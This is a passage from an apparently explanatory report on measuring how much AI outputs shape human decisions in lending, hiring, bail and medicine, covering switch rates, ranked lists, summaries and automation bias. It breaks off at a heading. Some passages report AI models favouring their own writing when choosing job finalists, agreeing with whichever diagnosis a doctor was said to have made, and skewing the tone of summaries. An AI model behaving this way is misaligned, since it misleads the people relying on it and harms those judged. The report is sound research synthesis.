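The argument for using outcomes is that they are what matters to the applicant. If the model penalizes applicants too heavily for old phone bills, the error affects them through the decisions the model changes, however conscientious the officers feel. Outcomes are also easier to measure than reviewers' thinking, and the result does not depend on what reviewers report about themselves.

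Good advice changes outcomes by improving decisions. In an experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), people performed better with recommendations designed to supply information they lacked than with those designed to automate the decision. If every changed outcome counted against classifying a system as advisory, a bank could earn that label by using a model so poor that its officers ignored it.

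The argument for independence is that the officer is there to catch the model's mistakes, and he can do that only if he examines the evidence and is willing to act on it. On this view, it does not matter if he often changes his mind, as long as he has a reason each time. But nobody can observe independence directly, because an officer may open every document and still defer to the score.

Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement independently. If so, the person and the system contribute separately; otherwise, the person is thinking through the system. Their example is an intensive care clinician who has used an AI warning system for so long that it has reshaped how she recognises danger, even when she overrides it. A loan officer might likewise learn to read credit files as the model does. His first judgement would then usually match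 the output, and the switch rate would not reflect the model's influence on him.

The two criteria diverge in a hypothetical office C, which has the same 200 initial disagreements as office A. Its reviewers switch in 120 of the 130 cases where the output is right, but in only 5 of the 70 where it is wrong. The output changes 125 outcomes in 1,000, so judged by effect it is influential. But the reviewers accept 92 per cent of the right outputs and 7 per cent of the wrong ones, which would be very unlikely if they were not weighing the evidence.

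The influence share can also be zero when no one has judged the cases. An officer might sign a thousand refusals without reading them, in cases so clear that he would have refused them all anyway, but he would sign a mistaken refusal just as readily.

The definitions of the four levels mention both criteria, so office C fits the advisory and influential levels at once. The switch rate on wrong outputs is probably the best single guide in such cases, because it measures how often the output displaces a correct judgement. It is 7 per cent in office C and 71 per cent in office A. "Advisory" is therefore a fair description for office C, provided that the bank also discloses the 125 changed outcomes, but not for office A.

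### Finding out what the reviewer would have decided

All these measures depend on knowing the reviewer's unaided decision or the right answer. Every method researchers use to obtain these can alter the behaviour being measured. Several known biases make an output look less influential than it is in everyday use, so a low figure deserves more suspicion than a high one.

#### Asking for a decision first

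The simplest method is to have reviewers record a decision before they see the output, as in the loan offices above. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this method. The assessor can then calculate how often each reviewer switched and see which decisions changed.

The weakness of having people decide before they see the tool's output is that they tend to stick to their first answer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who decided first revised only about 5 per cent of the judgements on which they disagreed with the tool. Another eleven radiologists saw the tool's results alongside the X-ray from the start. When the tool flagged a finding, they reported it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent among those who decided first. The groups were small and the difference is only weakly significant, but it suggests that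 deciding first reduces the tool's influence, which is what the method is supposed to measure. A bank whose officers normally see the score at once would therefore underestimate the score's influence if it used this method.

The bias could also run the other way. Reviewers who know the output is coming may put little effort into their first answer, and then switch more readily than they would if they had thought it through.

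A test that asks people to decide before seeing the output also misses the influence an output can have by agreeing with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Suppose an officer leans towards refusal, sees "refuse" and closes the file. Without the output, he might have asked for payslips and changed his mind. The test would record that the output had no influence.

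#### Withholding the output at random

A second method is to randomly show the output in some cases and hide it in others, while the software records its recommendation in both. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether arrested people could go free on a signed promise or had to deposit money first (cash bail). In about half the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score.

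The judge overrode 24.5 per cent of the visible recommendations and made decisions that differed from 30.1 per cent of the hidden ones. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The override rate alone might wrongly suggest that the recommendations had no effect. If the judge never moved away from a recommendation after first agreeing with it, the influence share was also about 5.6 per cent and the switch rate about 19 per cent.

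The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 per cent with the recommendation hidden and 25.6 per cent with it visible, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 per cent of cases with the recommendation hidden and 52 per cent with it visible. When the tool recommended release on a promise, the corresponding rates of cash bail were 15 and 11 per cent. A bank that compared only its overall approval rates before and after introducing a model could miss the model's influence in the same way.

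The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. This was hard to establish because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it could not easily fill in the table for office A. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomized trial can reveal the difference between the error rates with and without the output, even when neither rate is known.

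Random withholding works less well if reviewers carry habits from one case to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, suggest that a judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it to treat all cases consistently. The trial would then understate the effect the score would have if judges saw it in every case. The researchers who first analysed the Dane County data tested for effects between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect them.

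Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes in behaviour. They separate the immediate effect of seeing an output for the first time from the effect of getting used to it. They measure the quality of outcomes, but the same comparisons work for agreement. Imagine that office A randomly divided its reviewers into groups and compared them after a year:

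| Reviewers' experience of the output | Agreement with the output |
|---|---|
| Never saw it | 80% |
| See it today for the first time | 85% |
| Have seen it all year | 97% |
| Saw it all year until the bank removed it today | 88% |

Seeing the output raises reviewers' agreement with it by 17 points, 5 at once and 12 through habit. Reviewers who no longer see the output still agree with it more than those who never saw it, perhaps because they have learned to weigh cases as the model does. If the bank tested only its experienced reviewers, by hiding the output in a few cases, it would compare 97 per cent agreement with about 88 per cent and find an effect of 9 points instead of 17.

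Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning reviewers so that some always see the output, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered dates. An assessor can then estimate each effect without bias, but the estimates are less precise, and a design with twelve monthly periods needs at least 24 reviewers, more than many offices have. A trial that shows the output only half the time may also overstate its long-term influence if reviewers would tire of constant alerts and begin to ignore them.

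#### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated influence without hiding anything from the radiologists. The tool displayed a red triangle beside any finding to which it gave a confidence of at least 60 per cent. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the results from the start, and by 11 points among those who decided first.

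A bank could compare applicants whose estimated risk is just under 10 per cent with those just over it. If officers refuse far more of the second group, the system's recommendation to refuse is probably the reason. However, this comparison covers only borderline applicants, and it does not measure the effect of the score, which officers see for both groups.

#### Planting known errors

An assessor can also put deliberately wrong outputs into the queue and count how many the reviewers accept. Because the assessor chose the errors, they know the right answers.

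The choice of planted errors strongly affects the result, as two recent tests of AI programs that review scientific papers illustrate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first planted errors were too basic to separate good reviewers from poor ones, and making subtler errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper to keep the number in each copy realistic, and included a clean copy to measure false alarms. Without clean copies, a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Even carefully planted errors may not match the mistakes a system makes naturally.

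Planting errors frequently can also make reviewers more alert than usual. In Raji and Liu's model, people become less willing to follow an output as they see more errors in it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar in an AI reviewer, which checked more of a draft when told the error rate was higher, but the paper did not test people. If staff notice that a tenth of the outputs are suddenly wrong, they will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in an ordinary week.

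An officer who accepts a planted error may not have been influenced by the output, because they might have made the same mistake alone. The bank can check this by giving the same files to other officers without the output. If 80 per cent of officers accept a mistaken refusal, and 30 per cent of those working without it refuse the same applicant, the output accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points.

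## How rankings, filters and summaries shape a decision before review

Tests such as planted errors compare a reviewer's decision with a system's output about the same case. They can miss the influence of software that makes no recommendation but determines which cases, options and facts reach the reviewer. A recruiter who receives only a plain summary or a list of names has no recommendation to override, so the override rate and switch rate don't apply. The influence share still applies if an assessor can find out what the outcome would have been with a different summary or list.

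*Defining AI-Native Systems* offers a useful vocabulary here, although the paper is about software components and not about recruiters or loan officers. It describes a decision point as

*d* = (*X*, *I*, *J*),

where *X* is the set of options, *I* is the information available at the time of the choice, and *J* is the criterion for judging the options. One decision "dominates" another if its outcome determines the other's options, information or criterion. A tool that removes every applicant without a degree determines the recruiter's *X*. A summary determines her *I*, unless she opens the full file. A tool that scores "fit" by similarity to current staff determines *J* if she adopts the score as her idea of a good candidate.

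| Mechanism | What goes in | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can no longer notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | All cases and a rule for excluding some | The cases that pass | A good applicant whom the rule excluded |
| Ranking | All cases and a measure of fit | An ordered list | Anyone below the point where reading stops, and often how close the scores were |
| Alert threshold | All cases and a risk score | The cases above the threshold | The harmful cases that scored too low |
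| Default option | One choice, set in advance for every case | A form with that choice selected | What they would have chosen on a blank form |
| Pre-filled decision | The case file and a model's draft | A finished decision with reasons | The reasons for another answer that the draft omits |
| Summary | The full file | A short account of it | Evidence that the summary drops or rewords |

A pre-filled refusal is a recommendation that is not labelled as one. A default is different because it is the same for every case, so it contains no judgement about any particular case. It also fits the (*X*, *I*, *J*) scheme poorly, because it changes only the effort of choosing and not the officer's options, facts or criterion.

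### A thousand applications

Suppose a company advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. A tool scores each CV against the job description and lists the applicants in order. The recruiter has one day, so she reads the top 50 and invites ten people to interview. The company rejects everyone else.

The ranking settled the outcome for 950 applicants whose applications nobody read, so the tool is autonomous for them. For the other 50, it may be advisory, if the recruiter judges each CV on its contents, or influential, if she mostly invites people from the top of the page. A person made only 40 of the 990 rejections, but according to the company's records, a recruiter chose every interviewee and the software rejected no one.

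The recruiter judged no individual applicant by choosing to stop at 50, just as the bank manager judged none by setting the 10 per cent limit. The company might reply that she could have read further, but if she did, only the additional applicants whose applications she read would have had a human review.

Suppose she would have wanted to interview 30 of the 1,000 applicants if she had read every CV, and 18 of those 30 are in the top 50. Nothing on her screen would reveal the other 12. She could look for them by reading a random sample from below the cut-off, but even a sample of 100 of those 950 CVs would have only about a 75% chance of including at least one of the 12.

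The tool may also select on a criterion that nobody intended. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated recruitment in 24 occupational categories, with three language models each choosing four finalists from pools of ten. People had written some of the CVs, and the model doing the choosing had written the others. An unbiased choice would have averaged two of each, but the models favoured their own writing in every category. The simulation involved no real employers, but a recruiter who saw only the four finalists would be unlikely to discover why the model chose them.

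A ranked list can also hide uncertainty in its scores. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype in which recruiters can switch to a ranking that accounts for this uncertainty, which brings a different set of candidates to the top. A second table lists candidates whose position is especially uncertain. The table gives recruiters a reason to look beyond the usual shortlist, though they still have to read the applications.

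Even careful experiments can begin after a filter has already narrowed the pool. *Better Together* (2025) randomly varied whether recruiters saw a report on each candidate's AI interview when they drew up shortlists. Of 4,323 applicants, 1,108 completed the interview and entered the experiment. The design can measure how the report influenced decisions about those 1,108, but not how the interview requirement affected the other 3,215, some of whom may simply have lost interest.

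Real employers seem to misjudge their tools in the way the example suggests. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers, according to Carter (2026). The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to *Algorithms in the hiring room* by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

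### One product, several levels

The company uses one tool at more than one level, like the bank that automatically refuses only its riskiest applicants. The four levels describe what happens in a particular case, so a level applies to a path, the route that a group of cases takes through a process from input to outcome.

Fraud detection has the same structure, except that the people under suspicion are the ones who get a human review. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and its software flags 300 for investigators and pays the other 9,700 automatically. The software is autonomous for those 9,700, because not flagging a claim is also an output and takes effect without anyone's judgement. For the 300, it is advisory or influential, depending on how the investigators work.

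The investigators find fraud in 120 of the 300 flagged claims, so they know that 40 per cent of the flags were right and that 180 honest customers waited longer for their money. But they don't know how much fraud the software missed, and customers who were wrongly paid are unlikely to complain. If 1 per cent of the unflagged claims were fraudulent, the insurer paid 97 fraudulent claims, and the software caught only 120 of 217, or 55 per cent.

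The number of claims on each path can change even if the model stays the same. If the insurer cuts its investigation budget and flags only the 100 highest-scoring claims, another 200 move from human review to automatic payment. "Investigators review suspicious claims" is true both before and after the cut, so it doesn't show this change. An honest description would therefore give the number of cases on each path as well as the AI's level of authority there.

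### How much order matters

Even among the candidates a reviewer reads, position can affect the result. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that top-ranked candidates receive a disproportionate share of recruiters' attention. Fairness tests designed for separate yes-or-no decisions are therefore poorly suited to rankings.

The order in which reviewers see job applications can affect their ratings, even when no algorithm produces that order. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, examined how reviewers rated job applicants. The average rating was 3.35, but being rated first raised it to 3.52. That gap was as large as the one between the top candidate and the twelfth, who was on the borderline for an interview. An employer could spread this advantage among applicants by giving each reviewer the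 applications in a different random order. With a single ranked list, the same applicant gets the advantage from every reviewer.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also varied whether people first saw an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews. They asked 278 people to judge four products that a friend supposedly wanted. Participants read the product description, then one source, then the other, and rated the product after each stage. The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers rewrote them to make a positive and a negative version of each.

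Summaries moved people's attitude to the product towards the summary's view by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. In the regression estimates, the shift was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after. Reviews had much the same influence in either position. When the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. Readers can therefore correct much of a first impression, but only if they go on to read the original evidence.

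Participants often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28 per cent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 per cent. This analysis was exploratory, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, but the finding is still a reason to doubt an officer who says he reads the summary only for orientation.

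Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found a weaker effect of position. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of several debated health issues, with a summary at the top of the page, a summary in the middle, or no summary. Summaries that stressed benefits shifted attitudes in their direction by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no summary, and those that stressed harms did so by 0.27. Moving the summary from the middle to the top added 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the increase for harms was statistically significant. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

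The difference may arise because participants in the product experiment had to read the sources in a fixed order, while people looking at a search page could start wherever they liked. If so, a screen that opens with a summary and puts the file behind a button will influence decisions more than one that shows both together. Neither experiment used professionals responsible for real cases, so the figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in a loan office.

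### Summaries, drafts and prepared data

The rewritten product summaries were more one-sided than most real ones. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models change the tone of a text without being told to. Four models summarised product reviews and news interviews, and another model classified each text and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86 per cent of cases. About 6 per cent of summaries focused heavily on the beginning of the source, which could hurt an applicant whose explanation comes on the last page.

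Most changes in tone were between neutral and either positive or negative. No model turned more than 2.2 per cent of the texts from negative to positive. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes a follow-up experiment with 70 people. They said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52 per cent after reading the original review. But the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, so the 32-point gap reflects the effect of badly distorted summaries. Typical summaries would probably have a smaller effect. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama 3, were also old by 2026.

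An average can hide errors that mostly affect one group. *Soft deception by design*, a set of slides on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries were more favourable than the reviews by 0.23 on average, but by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. Alessa and colleagues found that the most common shift in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral, so the direction of the distortion depends on the material. A bank would need to test summaries of its own files and check separately whether they make weak applicants look stronger and whether they make strong ones look weaker.

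Language models also prepare decisions through work that looks even less like advice than a summary does. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions people make with these models and identified 17 roles for the model. In some, such as "judge", the model usually gives its own answer. As a "data processor", it extracts or reorganises information for a later step. They place this role towards the human end of their spectrum of control, but add that cleaning and structuring data involves value judgements that can affect the eventual outcome. For example, a form with one field for "missed payments" records a phone bill missed three years ago in the same way as a mortgage payment missed last month. In 48 of the papers, two or more roles were combined, so data tidied by one model may become the input to another's prediction.

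The researchers also tested GPT-4o in several roles on 100 radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung. It was right in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on its role and the information in the prompt. When they asked it for a second opinion, they told it once that a doctor had found a clot and once that a doctor had found none. For six reports it agreed with the doctor both times, so a hospital would be mistaken to record those agreements as independent confirmation.

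Drafted explanations showed a similar weakness. When asked to explain a positive result, the model described a small defect in a scan as "indicative of a pulmonary embolism". When asked to explain a negative result for the same report, it wrote that the defect "may not meet the threshold" for a diagnosis. A doctor who received either draft would see accurate evidence and a plausible argument, with no sign that the model could also produce the opposite argument. No doctors took part, so the test shows how the role changes the model's output but not how much that would change a diagnosis.

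### The person whose case it is

Most of this research is about how software affects the reviewer. In the philosophical paper *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), Ji objects that this leaves out the person subject to the decision. Even when a recruiter exercises sound judgement, an applicant may have no room to understand or question the terms of that judgement. Ji argues that much of a system's authority comes before the final decision, when merit becomes a score or need becomes a predicted cost.

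The term "opting" comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, often irreversible decisions that a person confronts as her own, as opposed to drifting into a future through circumstance or inertia. Ji argues that AI can preserve the appearance of opting while encouraging drift. For example, careers software might show a school-leaver five "suitable" occupations. She could compare them carefully and pick one without ever seeing the occupation she would have cared about most. Giving her better reasons for the five results would not fix that omission.

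The argument identifies a real gap in the usual measurements. The override rate, for instance, leaves out the 950 unread applicants. The broader claim about people's lives is harder to assess because Ji supports it with conceptual argument and illustrative cases, and does not measure how much AI narrows people's choices compared with the schools, families and employers that have always shaped them. The claim also applies better to choosing a career than to making an insurance claim for a broken windscreen.

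### Selection and steering

A sceptic could say that all of this is true of any source of information. Paper files omit things, clerks put them in some order, and before recruiters had ranking tools, they stopped reading when they were tired. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, though the human ones contained some too.

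Every display involves some selection, and the advantage of being rated first shows that even an arbitrary order can affect outcomes. This influence is not always harmful. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults, who either had no AI advice, had to click for it, saw it by default, or saw advice that encouraged reflection. It found that AI could reduce familiar errors of judgement, depending on the error and on the design.

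A display is reasonably neutral if it applies the same known rule to every case and keeps the rest of the file easy to open. Suppose the bank's screen shows only the past 24 months of each applicant's payments. It leaves out the woman's old phone bill, which may well help her, but the officer knows what is missing and can click to see it. A person chose that rule, and the software has made no judgement about her in particular. If a model instead picks the "five most relevant entries" for each applicant, it has already weighed the evidence, and the officer can't tell what it passed over without reading the whole file.

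On the four-word scale, the 24-month screen is informational. The five selected entries count as influential if they materially shape the outcome, even though they look informational too. The bank can test this by preparing two accurate selections from each file and randomly choosing which one the officers see. If they approve 60 per cent of 1,000 applications with one version and 52 per cent of another 1,000 with the other, the choice of entries probably changed at least about 8 per cent of outcomes. Equal approval rates would be weaker evidence that the choice has no effect, since opposite effects can cancel out, as they nearly did in Dane County.

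## Automation bias in the person who reviews

A reviewer can have the whole file, an accurate summary and the right to reject a recommendation, and still let a mistake through. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without checking it adequately. The advisory level depends on the reviewer judging independently, so automation bias can turn an advisory system into an influential one.

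Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. The officer makes one if he follows the screen's recommendation to refuse the applicant because of the unpaid phone bill, even though her file holds a receipt showing that she paid it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. The officer makes one if the figures on another applicant's payslip don't add up and he approves the loan because the software flagged nothing. The bank's override rate would not reveal either mistake, since he agreed with the output both times.

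Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count such an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the output. By access they mean that someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the evidence with enough effort. They exclude errors by people whose workload made checking unreasonable. This exclusion makes sense for deciding whether to blame the officer, but it matters less for classification, because the output still settled the case even if he had no time to open the receipt.

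### From cockpits to mammograms

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, pilots faced an engine fire, and the instruction on an automated checklist was to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

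Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. These students missed events that the computer failed to announce, and followed recommendations that contradicted their training and the instruments, which were always right. Students who relied solely on the instruments responded far more reliably, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

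Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed this research alongside work on complacency, a related failure in which people monitor an automated system poorly. They found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

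| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps include both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate how much accuracy a radiologist would lose compared with working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. It was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, which gave radiologists more reason to distrust it than a reliable product would.

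### Why reviewers follow wrong outputs

Skitka and her colleagues favoured the explanation that people save effort by using the output instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. An experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), supports this. Participants doing an annotation task with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

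In the same experiment, people who viewed AI more favourably also made fewer corrections, which fits the main rival explanation, excessive trust. Trust can come from a system's good record or just from its reputation. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Jovchevski and colleagues review, found that before seeing either at work, most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one.

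The two explanations probably apply to different situations. In Skitka's research, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance when the contrary information was in plain view. When people had to look for it, vigilance and effort mattered much more. An officer who has the applicant's receipt open in front of him and still refuses her probably trusts the model too much, but one who never opened the attachment may only have been saving time.

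Divided attention makes both problems worse, but the bias also appears when people have only one task. In an experiment with 120 final-year medical students, Lyell and colleagues compared electronic prescribing with and without decision support. In simple scenarios, incorrect support raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent. The students who made commission errors had often looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

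A reviewer may also treat the software as a colleague who shares the job, and check less because the case seems to have been checked already. If this diffusion of responsibility matters, making people accountable should help, but the evidence is mixed. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In a 1998 flight study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

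### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

The more reliable a system is, the more time its reviewer spends checking for each error found. If a full check takes ten minutes and one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer spends 100 minutes, on average, to find each wrong output. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. Most checks confirm the system's output, and each confirmation gives the reviewer more reason to skip the next check.

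Even an officer who checks everything has to decide what to do when he disagrees with the model. Suppose he would be right in 80 per cent of cases on his own, each case has two possible answers, and his mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The table shows how often he would be right when he and the model disagree.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | Officer right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
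| 99% | 206 | 8 | 4% |
| 96% | 224 | 32 | 14% |
| 90% | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| 60% | 440 | 320 | 73% |

With a 99 per cent accurate model, an officer who always deferred to it would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and one who always followed his own judgment would make 200. Deferring is the better rule, but it lets through the eight model errors he could have caught. To catch them without rejecting many correct outputs, he needs evidence in the file of which disagreements are model errors.

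The last row shows the danger if the model deteriorates. An officer who still believes that it is 96 per cent accurate will expect to be wrong in most disagreements, when he is now right in nearly three-quarters of them. He would disagree with the model about twice as often as before, so he could notice the change, but only if he kept count and suspected the model before doubting his own judgment.

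How often people expect to find a problem may affect their judgement in other ways. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists subconsciously change how readily they flag an image when software fills their list with images that are more likely to show cancer. If so, that is another reason to use few planted test errors.

### Forty-eight doctors and a failing system

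*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a trusted system deteriorates. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of each recording, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers said that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that they became steadily less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings.

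| Block | Right recommendations | False alarms | Missed abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the display also came from a different recording than the sound, as another sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half gave an answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers had predicted that deciding first would help people reject wrong recommendations.

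Average accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have accepted about 42 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Deciding before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, against 64.6 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The interaction between group and block was statistically significant, but each group had only 24 people, so the evidence that deciding first fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

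The participants who decided first also showed how well people performed unaided. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become much harder, and the mismatched display is unlikely to explain the whole decline. These participants gave up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations, and their confidence in their first answers fell even though their accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

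Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the system's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. By the last block, someone who was right 80 per cent of the time alone would have disagreed with about eight in ten recommendations, rather than the roughly two in ten expected with a 96 per cent accurate system.

The participants who deferred to the broken system had made the opposite mistake in the first block, where they rejected correct recommendations from a good one. The AI was wrong in 10% of those cases, but the participants were wrong in 18.5%. Even if they had followed every wrong recommendation, the other 8.5 percentage points of error must have come from rejecting correct ones.

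The experiment's results may apply only partly elsewhere. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or habit may have contributed to the results. Few working systems fail as quickly and completely as this one did, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient. A milder failure might do less damage but would be harder to notice.

### When people resist

Automation bias is not universal. Researchers have documented *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even though it outperforms them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. An officer who has caught one absurd refusal may therefore dismiss later ones that are right.

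Some experts resist wrong outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which wrongly marked an aneurysm. With the false findings, the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent. But each figure is based on only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were clearly swayed by wrong outputs.

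Low rates can also reflect how researchers count. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task and recorded automation bias of no more than 9.0 per cent in either group, but it counted only commission errors. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help, and in 38 of them, or 7 per cent, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives the advantage of this measure as separating automation bias from other errors. But the 560 estimates include cases where the advice was good or the expert already agreed with it, so the 7 per cent can't be compared with the 42 per cent from the heart-sound study, where every output in the block was wrong.

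People may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, a pattern they call *selective adherence*. They did not find it among civil servants, tested soon after a national scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm. With selective adherence, a bank's officers could override harsh recommendations for some groups and accept them for others, while the average override rate still looked reassuring.

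Studies also disagree about how much it matters that advice comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. People had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that the source did matter in a game where players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when supposed AI advice encouraged it. The same advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect. This disagreement matters little for classification, because an output that displaces correct judgements is influential whether people defer to it because it comes from a machine or would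 defer to a colleague in the same way.

### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Explanations

Explaining an AI system's output often does little to reduce automation bias. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent when they received systematically biased AI predictions, and was 63.9 per cent when the same predictions came with explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Explanations can even increase unwarranted trust. When Dzindolet and colleagues told people why an automated aid might make mistakes, people trusted it more, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

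*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. "Refused because of an unpaid phone bill" would meet this condition if the screen linked the phrase to the receipt, because the officer could see the mistake in seconds. A chart showing that payment history contributed 31 per cent of the score would not, because he cannot check the number.

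#### Confidence displays and plainer outputs

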